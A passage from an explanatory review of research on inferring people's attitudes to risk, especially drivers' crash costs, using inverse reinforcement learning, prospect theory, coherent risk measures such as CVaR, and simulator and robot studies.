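|---|---|---|---|
| Crash weight | 100,000 | 97,077 | 97,556 |
| Speed uncertainty α | 0.08 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Time horizon τ | 5 seconds | 5.09 seconds | 5.04 seconds |
| Weight on losing speed | 4 | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The average crash weight stayed within 3 per cent of the search's starting value. The approximate headway formula suggests that the recordings did little to constrain the weight, though the starting value could also have been an excellent guess. In both periods, the weights fitted to individual drivers ranged from 50,000 to 149,000, and by the formula, going from one end of this range to the other changes the headway by only 0.09 seconds. The range runs from half the starting value to about one and a half times it. Two groups of drivers are unlikely to have had exactly the same extremes, so these look more like limits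 of the search than real differences between drivers.

Recordings contain more than average headways. Two parameter settings that produce the same steady gap can still differ in how sharply the driver brakes or speeds up, so a more thorough search might narrow down the crash weight. But counting crashes may not help. In one set of simulations with a bottleneck, Hamdar and colleagues gave every driver a crash weight of 50,000, then 500, 5 and 0.5. None of these values produced a crash, although slow reactions did.

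The model therefore partly supports risk neutrality, since a risk-neutral driver keeps a realistic distance when the crash penalty is large enough. But a driver who overweights crashes would keep nearly the same distance, so the fit is not evidence that real drivers weight crashes by their actual probability.

### When mistaken beliefs end up in the cost function

A modeller who wrongly assumes that a person weights outcomes by their probabilities will infer a collision cost that combines how bad the crash is with how much the person overweights its probability.

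Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from their decisions over time. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choices alone cannot reveal both people's rewards and their beliefs about what their actions will cause. Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. That assumption may be wrong for a driver who has never crashed, or for one who has just had a fright. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that when a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the learned reward can reflect their beliefs as well as what they want.

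Sometimes researchers know the reward people are pursuing and can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who we can reasonably assume want to win the game. Economists could use the directions in which the players serve to estimate how they think each direction affects their chance of winning. Nobody has a comparable figure for how bad a crash would be for a particular driver.

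A model that fits recorded behaviour closely can still mispredict behaviour when the crash risk changes. Rawat and Rust point out that a modeller can always reproduce recorded choices perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its frequency. If 80 drivers in 100 hang back and 20 follow closely, the rewards are ln 0.8 and ln 0.2. The noisily rational formula, with its coefficient set to 1, then returns the 80:20 split exactly. But these rewards don't include the probability of a crash, so the model predicts the same split on dry tarmac and on ice.

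### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight mistake about the probabilities can lead to a badly wrong cost function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite preferences are 1 apart. For the noisily rational model and the other standard models, they show that any error in the assumed probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward 0.5 or more away from the true one, and at 0.5 the two are almost unrelated.

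Different cost functions can give an action the same average cost. Suppose an action always carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash. One cost function assigns 1,000 to a crash and nothing to a safe trip, while another assigns nothing to a crash and 10.1 to a safe trip. Both give the action an average cost of about 10, so a risk-neutral model predicts the same behaviour with either. If the chance of a crash rises to 2 per cent, the averages become 20 and about 9.9, and the predictions differ.

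No sensible modeller would accept the second cost function, since it penalises safe trips but not crashes. The theorem describes the worst case across all possible reward functions, and a modeller who allows only a few plausible features excludes many of the worst ones. Skalse and Abate also leave prospect theory to future work, so their results do not show how large the error would be for people whose choices follow its weighting curve.

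Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also show that small biases in the model of a person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, a somewhat better model of how drivers treat risk lowers the limit on the error in the inferred costs.

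Simulations suggest that modelling the right type of bias matters more than measuring its strength exactly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gave simulated people various biases and tested how well a robot could infer what they wanted. When the robot treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. However, the paper's bias based on prospect theory changes only how people value outcomes, not how they weight probabilities, so the simulations did not test the weighting curve.

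Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the larger collision cost more directly in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and had artificial users say which of two robot actions they preferred. A risk-neutral learning program could give collisions whatever weight best explained these preferences. A second program also estimated the parameters of cumulative prospect theory.

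The risk-neutral program chose better actions for risk-neutral users because it had fewer parameters to learn. When users followed prospect theory, with parameters based on the 1992 estimates, the second program improved steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the risk-neutral program remained worse even though it could adjust the collision weight.

This does not show that the same would happen with real people, because Tung and colleagues generated the preferences from the same theory that the better program was built on. The artificial users were also loss averse and had a curved value function, so overweighting may explain only part of the difference. And because the simulation ran each action 50 times, it could not represent any probability below 2 per cent, which is far higher than the risk of a crash on most roads.

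### More observations, and what they cannot settle

A modeller can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same person in different settings. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain a person's behaviour equally well in one setting but imply entirely different behaviour when the probabilities or the rewards change. They also prove that seeing the person's best actions in every possible setting would leave only one utility function that fits.

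Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a small game with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, a pattern that no set of fixed costs can reproduce.

Well-chosen questions might reveal a person's attitude to risk fairly quickly. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulations in which an algorithm used an artificial agent's repeated choices to estimate which rule the agent used to score risks. Even when the agent picked its preferred option only 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm produced a rough estimate after about 100 rounds. Drivers cannot make 100 choices about real crashes at known odds, so researchers have to use simulators, as Singh and colleagues did when they compared the cost weights that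 two models inferred.

Better data can show whether a single collision cost predicts what a driver does, but it may not show what the driver wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a driver who hangs back may want to avoid crashes and plan well, or may want to crash but plan so badly that they always choose the action least likely to cause one.

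Observing more situations does not remove this ambiguity, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanation, which reverses both the reward and the planner, is about as simple as the sensible one. To exclude it, a modeller has to make assumptions about what counts as rational that cannot be derived from observations alone.

Interpreting the weighting curve requires the same kind of assumption. Suppose we know that the person in the first table behaves as if a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 were a chance of nearly 4 per cent. The person may be making a mistake about risk and would want a machine to correct it. Or living with a small chance of disaster may itself be unpleasant, and the person is right to pay to avoid it. Both interpretations predict the same choices, but a car driving for the person would count the loss as 1,000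 under the first and 3,970 under the second.

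## Does a risk-sensitive model predict drivers better in a simulator?

In a driving simulator, researchers decide how often the car ahead brakes, so they know the odds that the driver faces. Singh and colleagues used a simulator to compare two models of ten drivers. One model was risk-neutral. The other also estimated how heavily each driver weighed the different things the car ahead might do. It predicted the gap between the cars better for all ten drivers, with errors 2.6 to 22 per cent smaller than the risk-neutral model's. How far this result applies to crashes depends on how the model represents risk and on what the drivers had to lose.

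### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that a person can compare actions. The average is one such rule. Singh and colleagues assumed that each driver uses some coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four axioms Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one action costs no more than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher |
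| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of 30 seconds to an action adds exactly 30 to its risk |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every possible cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | The risk of two uncertain costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks |

Taking the average satisfies all four axioms, and so does taking only the worst possible outcome. A curved utility function usually breaks positive homogeneity, because doubling a large loss more than doubles how bad it feels.

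Positive homogeneity also lets a coherent rule avoid Rabin's problem, in which refusing a small bet implies refusing absurdly good large ones. Someone who treats the chance of losing a 50-50 bet as 55 per cent will refuse to risk $100 to gain $110, because 55 per cent of $100 is more than 45 per cent of $110. But they will risk $1,000 to gain $1,300, because 45 per cent of $1,300 is more than 55 per cent of $1,000.

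Artzner and colleagues meant the axioms as standards for rational assessments of risk, so people may not follow them. But one of them, positive homogeneity, fits Fehr-Duda's finding that attitudes to losses did not change consistently as the stakes rose.

### The worst average over a set of probabilities

When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a theorem shows that every coherent risk measure has the same form. For each one there is a set P of probability distributions such that the risk of an uncertain cost Z is

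ρ(Z) = the highest average of Z over all distributions q in P.

Singh and colleagues call this set the risk envelope. If it contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the person plans for the worst outcome, however unlikely.

Suppose a driver thinks the chance that the leader will brake is between 0.2 and 0.6. Following closely costs 10 if the leader brakes and nothing otherwise, so its highest average cost is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hanging back costs 5 if the leader does not brake, because the driver falls too far behind, and nothing otherwise, so its highest average cost is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The driver therefore judges following closely as if the chance of braking were 0.6 and hanging back as if it were 0.2, and no single estimate of that chance would produce both costs.

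A coherent risk measure explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment in the same way. People there prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays $10. Suppose a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. At worst, a bet on either colour is worth $4 on average. The same bet on the known urn is worth $5, so the person prefers the known urn whichever colour pays. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which the person thinks any mixture is possible and so values the unknown urn at nothing.

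Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. It may matter on the road, where drivers don't know how likely the car ahead is to brake. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2010 laboratory study by John Hey and colleagues, in which a similar worst-average model predicted one-off choices with unknown odds better than various other models did.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a well-known coherent risk measure. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose the leader brakes with probability 0.3, which costs the follower 10, and the follower otherwise loses nothing. The average cost is 3. At α = 0.5, CVaR covers only the worst half of cases. Braking accounts for 0.3 of the total probability, and cases without any cost make up the remaining 0.2, so

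CVaR = (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 6.

The average would also be 6 if the leader braked with probability 0.6. In general, the envelope for CVaR contains every distribution in which no outcome has more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 1, it contains only the true probabilities, so CVaR equals the average.

For rare crashes, CVaR adds less than it may seem to. Suppose the only possible cost is a crash that costs C, and its probability p is smaller than α. The worst fraction α of cases then includes every crash, so

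CVaR = pC ÷ α.

A risk-neutral model with a collision penalty of C ÷ α gives exactly the same score as CVaR. Adding a guaranteed loss doesn't change this, because it raises both models' scores equally. In the opening example, a driver who uses CVaR with α = 0.25 gives following closely a score of 10 + 10 ÷ 0.25 = 50 lost seconds. Hanging back loses 30, so the driver hangs back. A risk-neutral driver who counts a crash as 4,000,000 lost seconds instead of 1,000,000 also gets 50 for following closely.

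CVaR therefore has the same weakness as a larger collision cost. With α = 0.25, it multiplies a 1 per cent chance of a crash by about four, close to what the 1992 loss curve from prospect theory does. But it also multiplies a 0.01 per cent chance by four, while the 1992 curve multiplies it by about 17.

CVaR and a larger collision cost give different answers when the probability of the bad outcome is greater than α. If the leader brakes with probability 0.3 and α is 0.2, every case in the worst fifth involves braking. CVaR is then 10, the cost when the leader brakes, and cannot go higher, whereas dividing that cost by α would give an average of 15.

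They also differ when other costs vary. If 1 trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, the worst 5 per cent of 100,000 trips is 5,000 trips, of which on average only one ends in a crash and the rest have long delays. CVaR at α = 0.05 may then depend more on a driver's dislike of traffic jams than on their fear of crashing.

### Separating costs from probabilities

Estimating both a driver's costs and the driver's envelope is difficult because the model multiplies costs by probabilities. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) notes that a person's costs are even harder to infer when a modeller must also estimate a coherent risk measure.

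In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues reduced the difficulty by dividing the driving around each of the leader's manoeuvres into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver does not know what the leader will do next, and in the "react" phase, the driver has seen the manoeuvre and responds to it. Reactions involve no uncertainty in this model, so they show how much the driver minds being too close or too far away, whatever the driver thinks of the odds. Once the modeller knows this, the driver's preparations show how heavily the driver weighs each possible manoeuvre.

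Their program starts with every possible distribution and discards those that the driver's actions rule out. For example, a driver who speeds towards the leader just before its next manoeuvre is probably not planning as if the leader were almost certain to brake. But the method assumes that every action is the best one available, so it cannot allow for mistakes. It also never restores a discarded distribution. Majumdar and colleagues say that if a driver switched from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, the program would still classify the driver as risk-averse.

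Singh and colleagues later used maximum likelihood, which does allow for mistakes. They gave each plan a the probability

P(a) ∝ exp(−β ρ(a)),

where ρ(a) is the risk of the plan and β does the same job as the rationality coefficient θ. This is the noisily rational formula with the worst average in place of the ordinary one.

They described a driver's envelope by the lowest and highest probability it allowed for each of the leader's four manoeuvres. The program adjusted these eight limits and the weights on six kinds of cost to make the driver's recorded actions as likely as possible.

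The modelled driver looks three seconds ahead, which covers two of the leader's manoeuvres. To keep the calculation manageable, the driver chooses from 15 ways of driving for the first 1.5 seconds and five for the next 1.5. Singh and colleagues obtained these options by grouping similar stretches of the participant's own driving.

The risk-neutral model used the same options, kinds of cost and formula, but averaged the costs using the true probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres. It therefore assumed both that drivers average their costs and that they know these probabilities.

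### Ten drivers and an erratic leader

The ten participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Singh and colleagues told them to follow the leader as closely as possible while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the simulator picked the leader's next manoeuvre at random. The probability was 0.3 each for carrying on as before, accelerating and slowing down, and 0.1 for changing lanes.

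Participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing, but not the probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for about a minute to provide the training data and another minute for the test data. Everyone faced the same sequence of manoeuvres.

The model penalised the driver for being very close to the leader or far behind it, travelling at a different speed from it, being out of line with it, changing acceleration abruptly and leaving the road.

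Singh and colleagues divided the test drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and measured how far each model's predictions were from what the participant did. The table shows how much the risk-sensitive model reduced the error compared with the risk-neutral one.

| Quantity predicted | Least improved participant | Average of the ten | Most improved participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the leader | 2.6% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
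| Difference in speed | −0.3% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Sideways position | −2.7% | 11.0% | 22.2% |
| Sideways speed | −3.0% | 9.8% | 22.9% |

The risk-sensitive model includes the risk-neutral one as a special case, so it should always fit the training data at least as well. On the test data, however, a model with eight extra parameters can easily do worse. If both models were equally good at predicting the gap, the risk-sensitive one would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better for all ten participants. The improvement is probably real, although ten people following the same sequence of manoeuvres is a small sample.

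It is less clear that caution about braking explains the improvement. Singh and colleagues say that risk aversion in this task came mainly from the leader speeding up and slowing down, so it should have had little effect on sideways movement. Yet the errors in sideways position fell by about the same percentage as the errors in the gap. The sideways errors were small to begin with, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres, but the result suggests that some of the improvement came from using a more flexible model.

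### Three participants with different weights

Predictions of the gap improved most for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. In the fitted envelope, the chance that the leader would slow down ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, although the true chance was 0.3. Bad luck in the training minute is unlikely to explain this difference, because someone who kept count over 40 manoeuvres would usually see the leader slow down in 16 to 44 per cent of them.

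At one point, the cars came within four car lengths of each other and participant 2 braked. The risk-sensitive model had given braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the participant would most likely get even closer.

The risk-neutral model predicted participant 2's driving clearly better at four moments. At two of them, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about 1.5 seconds too early. At another it predicted less acceleration than the participant showed, and at the last it predicted less slowing. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to a shortage of training data, which left too much uncertainty in the model's estimate of how heavily the participant weighed braking.

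At all four of these moments, the cars were five or six car lengths apart. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk-sensitive model makes its worst mistakes when there is little danger. This is part of their case that the model is most useful where a collision is possible, but the evidence comes from a few moments in one participant's drive. They do not report whether the model also did best at close range for the other nine.

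Participant 5's fitted envelope was almost the opposite of participant 2's. It gave very little weight to the leader slowing down but allowed a wide range of probabilities for the leader accelerating. The risk-sensitive model still reduced the error in the gap by 13.3 per cent, because it better predicted when this participant would brake early.

CVaR could not represent participant 5. Its envelope always contains the true probabilities, so it never scores an action below that action's average cost. The fitted envelope does not have to contain the true probabilities, so it can also describe someone who is too optimistic.

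Singh and colleagues suggest that participant 5 braked early because they were unsure whether the leader would accelerate. That is an odd reason to brake for safety, since an accelerating leader moves away. The model's numbers for this participant may instead reflect some other habit that the model left out. If they do describe what the participant thought, the participant gave the dangerous manoeuvre too little weight, which contradicts the general claim that people overweight severe outcomes.

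For participant 4, who followed at about three car lengths, the fitted envelope was small and close to the true probabilities. The two models were about equally accurate, as we would expect for a risk-neutral driver.

Every participant saw the leader perform the same manoeuvres, so differences in the leader's behaviour cannot explain why their envelopes differed so much. A model that assumed the same extra caution for everyone would have suited participant 2 but worsened the predictions for participants 4 and 5.

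### Could different cost weights explain the results?

Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs in a risk-neutral model is not enough. As evidence, they give each model's fitted weights for participants 2 and 5.

| Cost | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being very close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
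| Being far behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For participant 2, the two models have similar weights except on being very close, but their predictions differ considerably, so most of the improvement seems to come from the envelope. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model puts two and a half times as much weight on being very close as the risk-sensitive model does, and much less on being far behind. These different weights seem to make up for the risk-neutral model's lack of any other way to represent the participant's caution, but it still predicted the test drive less well.

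These comparisons show that changing the weights on these particular costs could not make the risk-neutral model predict drivers as well as the risk-sensitive one. It might have done so with a realistic collision cost, but neither model had one. The nearest equivalent was the penalty for being very close, which starts only when the gap falls below 2.5 metres, where the cars are almost touching, and rises gradually with no jump when they collide.

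With participant 2's risk-sensitive weights, the penalty at each moment is only about 0.17 for closing the last 2.5 metres until the measured gap is zero, but about 0.37 for staying six car lengths behind. Taken literally, these weights mean the participant would rather have hit the leader than follow it at their usual distance. More likely, the recordings contain almost no information about how much the participant minds being within 2.5 metres, because someone who usually drives 25 metres behind rarely gets that close.

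This limits what we can learn about crashes from the study. A risk-neutral model with a penalty that started earlier or rose more steeply might have matched the risk-sensitive model, but Singh and colleagues did not test that.

### Risk aversion or wrong beliefs?

The risk-neutral model assumed that participants knew the true odds, though nobody had told them. If participant 2 believed that the leader would slow down 70 per cent of the time, a risk-neutral model using that belief would also predict very cautious driving.

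A fairer comparison would include a third model, in which each driver averages costs over one set of probabilities that the program estimates from that driver's behaviour. If this model predicted as well as the risk-sensitive one, the improvement would come from mistaken beliefs. If it did worse, that would be evidence that people judge different actions by different probabilities, as they seem to in Ellsberg's experiment. Singh and colleagues did not include such a model, but they acknowledge that the task could involve either ambiguity or known risk, depending on how much participants learned from the training minute.

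As with insurance customers, drivers who misjudge the odds should change their behaviour when they learn the true ones, but drivers who dislike risk might not. Singh and colleagues measured only about a minute of test driving and kept the odds the same throughout, so they could not use this difference to tell whether drivers misjudged the odds or disliked risk.

The fitted envelope also can't be used to predict how the same person would weigh a 1 in 1,000 chance. Its range of 0.5 to 0.85 was fitted to a leader that slows down with probability 0.3, and unlike CVaR, it comes with no rule for how the envelope changes when the true probabilities change.

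### When the leader rarely slows down

In the study by Singh and colleagues, the leader slowed down once every five seconds on average, so the dangerous manoeuvre was routine. The earlier experiment by Majumdar and colleagues is a better test of how people treat rare events.

In that experiment, ten people used a joystick to control a car following another. Every two seconds, the lead car drove at its normal speed, sped up, slowed down or drifted to one side. It slowed down with a probability of 0.025, or once every 80 seconds on average. Participants scored higher for following more closely. One bar on the screen showed this score, and another counted down to the lead car's next manoeuvre. Majumdar and colleagues warned participants of "significant penalties" for overtaking the lead car, but did not tell them the odds of each manoeuvre.

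Two participants were at opposite extremes. Participant 1 dropped back just before each of the leader's manoeuvres and moved close again afterwards. The envelope fitted to this participant assigned a high probability to the leader slowing down. Participant 8 stayed close throughout, and the fitted envelope assigned slowing down a very low probability. The insurance experiments showed a similar split between people who dread an unlikely loss and people who seem to ignore it.

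The results for the whole group were mixed. The table gives the average error in predicting the distance behind the leader.

| Participant | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 6.0 |

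The risk-sensitive model predicted eight of the ten participants better than the risk-neutral model did, and reduced the error by about 30 per cent for participant 10. But its error for participant 9 was twice the risk-neutral model's, so its average error was only slightly lower. The program had ruled out almost no distributions for participant 9, so it predicted that this person would plan for the worst. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the program may have needed more training data.

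Rare events make this problem worse, because a short recording may not include any. If the leader slows down with probability 0.025 every two seconds, it has a 47 per cent chance of not slowing down at all in a given minute. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that participant 1 dropped back even farther than the model predicted because participants had rarely seen the leader slow down and so did not know exactly how slow it would get.

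The countdown may also have encouraged the pattern the model predicted best. Majumdar and colleagues point out that without the countdown, cautious drivers might keep a large, constant gap. Real drivers don't know when the car ahead will next do something unexpected.

Nobody could be hurt in either experiment, so participants may have avoided collisions because they wanted to follow the instructions or get a good score. People may also take more or fewer chances with an imaginary car than with a real one. The experiments can show that people differ in how they respond to an unpredictable leader, but not how heavily they would weigh a crash that could injure them.

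### Later tests

Chen and colleagues used the same approach in another driving simulator, but programmed the leading car to make manoeuvres that would reveal more about the driver behind it. In tests with artificial drivers, this helped the program learn their envelopes faster and more reliably. With human drivers, they looked at single continuous drives and did not compare the results with a risk-neutral model. In one example, a participant kept up a high speed although the gap to the leading car had been closing rapidly for about four seconds, and the program inferred that this person thought the leading car was unlikely to slow down.

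Chen and colleagues found it hard to repeat the experiment with the same person, because people tended to change their driving style between sessions to do better. They also note that the method assumes a fixed envelope, although people can revise their view of the odds as they watch the leader. If people do this, an envelope fitted to the first minute of a drive may describe the second minute poorly.

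*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) used the driving game to train software. It added a hard brake with a probability of 0.002 every 1.5 seconds, so about 4 per cent of the 30-second drives included one. A program trained to maximise its average score had occasional accidents. Another, trained to do as well as possible in the worst 1 per cent of drives, kept a larger gap and avoided accidents. A rare hard brake can therefore make a risk-averse driver behave differently from a risk-neutral one, but the experiment does not show which of them people resemble.

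| Study | Dangerous manoeuvre | Average time between occurrences | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Slowing down | 5 seconds | Ten people |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Slowing down | 80 seconds | Ten people |
| Greenberg and colleagues | Hard braking | 12.5 minutes | Software |

The version with hard braking would be a better test of how people treat rare danger, but it would take much longer to run. Each participant would have to drive for more than two hours to experience ten hard brakes on average.

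Some related work uses data from real roads, but none of it repeats the comparison. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ratliff and Mazumdar developed a different method for inferring attitudes to risk and applied it to a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. According to Singh and colleagues, the modeller has to choose the form of the risk measure and the utility function in advance with this method, whereas theirs can recover any coherent risk measure of a broad type.

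*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted cost weights to recordings of real drivers, including weights for the risk of a collision in front and behind. Most drivers put a lot of weight on reducing both risks, but they differed in how much they cared about speed, comfort and the effect on other drivers. This supports the idea that a cost function can capture some of a driver's caution on real roads, but it does not show whether a coherent risk measure would have captured more.

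*Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (2024) assumes that drivers act mainly on risk. It uses American traffic recordings to develop and check a model in which a limit on acceptable risk sets how cautious or aggressive the simulated driver is. Because the model builds in that assumption, a good fit would not show whether drivers also give rare dangers extra weight.

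The simulator method would not transfer easily to real roads. Lazzati and Metelli point out that its division into preparing and reacting can describe fewer situations than the standard framework for sequential decisions. In the simulator, the leader made one of a few manoeuvres at fixed times and did not respond to the participant. On a road, the car ahead can brake at any moment, and its driver may do so because the car behind is too close.

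## Does prospect theory help robots and cars predict people?

Prospect theory's weighting function covers every probability from 0 to 1, unlike the envelopes fitted to drivers in simulators. Several teams have therefore built prospect theory into models that robots and automated cars could use to predict people. Their experiments show that people often choose a safer option over a riskier one with a slightly better average outcome, but give much weaker evidence that the weighting function is the reason.

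### Six parameters instead of one

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) kept the noisily rational formula but replaced the average reward of each action a with its prospect-theory score, S(a). The chance that a person chooses a is then proportional to exp(θS(a)). They also rescaled the decision weights to add up to 1.

The noisily rational model has one adjustable number, θ. The new model adds five more: two exponents for the value curve, two for the weighting curves, and the extra weight on losses. If all five equal 1, the new model reduces to the noisily rational one.

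With other parameter values, the model can predict that most people will choose the action with the lower average reward. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters could make the model overfit when the robot has little data. The model also needs the rewards and probabilities that the person faces as inputs.

### Stopping at a yellow light

Before an automated car turns left across the path of an oncoming car whose light has just turned yellow, it has to predict whether the other driver will stop. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 online participants to imagine being that driver, on the way to return a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, and a fine for returning the car late if they stopped.

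The chance of the light turning red was either 5 or 95 per cent. Some questions stated this chance, some gave no figures, and others described what had happened to earlier drivers, such as 19 red lights for 380 drivers who accelerated. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

Most participants chose to stop in every condition. At 95 per cent, stopping had the better average, but at 5 per cent accelerating did.

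Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the divergence between the predicted and actual shares of people who stopped, so lower scores are better. Across all conditions, the prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. If 70 per cent of drivers stopped, the predictions would be off by about 4 and 13 percentage points respectively. The whole advantage came from the 5 per cent condition, and the difference between the models at 95 per cent was not significant.

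This comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored the models on the same answers they had fitted them to, and a model with six parameters can reproduce almost any split between two options. The noisily rational model cannot give the worse option more than a 50 per cent chance, so it was bound to fit worse when most people chose that option, stopping, in the 5 per cent condition. The fitted curves also differed between the two conditions, showing risk aversion at 5 per cent and near neutrality at 95, so the study did not test whether a single weighting curve explains both.

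The models also disagree only when the options' average outcomes are close. A 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, so a risk-neutral driver accelerates if being late costs more than that. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the new model predicts that a driver will usually stop until being late costs about $46. Above that, both models predict that the driver will accelerate. When Kwon and colleagues asked questions in which the averages were far apart, people chose the option with the better average 93 per cent of the time.

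A risk-neutral model would give the same $46 limit if drivers treated the ticket as costing a little over $900. They might do so because they dislike breaking the law or because they imagine a crash as well as a fine. Kwon and colleagues did not test a model with a larger penalty.

The study was motivated by the danger of a driver running the light while an automated car is turning, but the participants chose to stop. A car that wrongly expected them to accelerate would have waited unnecessarily, which wastes time but does not cause a crash. To study reckless drivers, Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95 per cent and simulated groups in which different shares of drivers accelerated. The prospect-theory model fitted the aggressive groups better, so it can describe such drivers, but the simulation is not evidence of how real drivers behave.

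### Stacking cups with a robot

Kwon and colleagues next tested whether better predictions make a robot a better partner. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable tower took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80 per cent of the time and then earned nothing, so it averaged 21 points.

In the online version, 50 people watched five videos of each tower, including one in which the unstable tower stayed up, and then said which they would build. An article by the Stanford AI Lab reports that people preferred the stable tower 84 per cent of the time in the preliminary studies. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7. The noisily rational model scored −1.3, about the same as a model that predicted an even split.

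Ten people then worked with the real robot. After ten practice towers, each person built one tower with the robot using the noisily rational model and one with it using the prospect-theory model. The participants chose the stable tower 75 per cent of the time. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to change course. With the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled less far. Both differences were statistically significant, though the sample was small.

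Participants also rated the prospect-theory robot as more efficient, but not significantly better at understanding them or predicting their choices. Kwon and colleagues treat the arm's shorter path as a sign of safety, but nobody faced a harmful collision, and the shorter path mainly shows that the robot reached for the wrong cup less often.

The averages were so close that a small penalty for a collapse would also have corrected the robot's prediction. If people minded a collapse as much as losing 1.25 points, the two towers would be equally good on average. With any larger penalty, a risk-neutral model would predict that people would choose the stable tower.

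Overweighting does not explain why participants chose the stable tower, because the unlikely outcome was the prize. With the 1992 parameters, the unstable tower scores 15.7 and the stable tower 14.0, so prospect theory predicts the wrong choice. The model can fit the choices only if its value curve flattens faster than in 1992, or if it overweights the prize less. Expected utility can fit them too, since raising every reward to the power 0.95 is enough to make the stable tower better. Participants had also learned the odds from videos or practice, and people who learn that way tend to give rare outcomes too little weight.

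### Predicting new choices

A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence for prospect theory, because it tested the models on choices they had not been fitted to. Seventeen people each played two maze games. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to a person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Each game had two versions with the same walls but different rewards, and players knew only that they had a 95 per cent chance of being in the first version and a 5 per cent chance of the second.

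The prospect-theory model predicted the moves better overall. In one choice, 12 of the 17 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. In another, 15 chose a path worth about 0.9 points over one worth 1.6 with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, even though the risky path had the better average.

The 1992 parameters predict both majority choices. A larger penalty for losses could explain why players avoided the second gamble, but not why they accepted the first. Overweighting a 5 per cent chance explains both. But the players had only two minutes per game and played for points.

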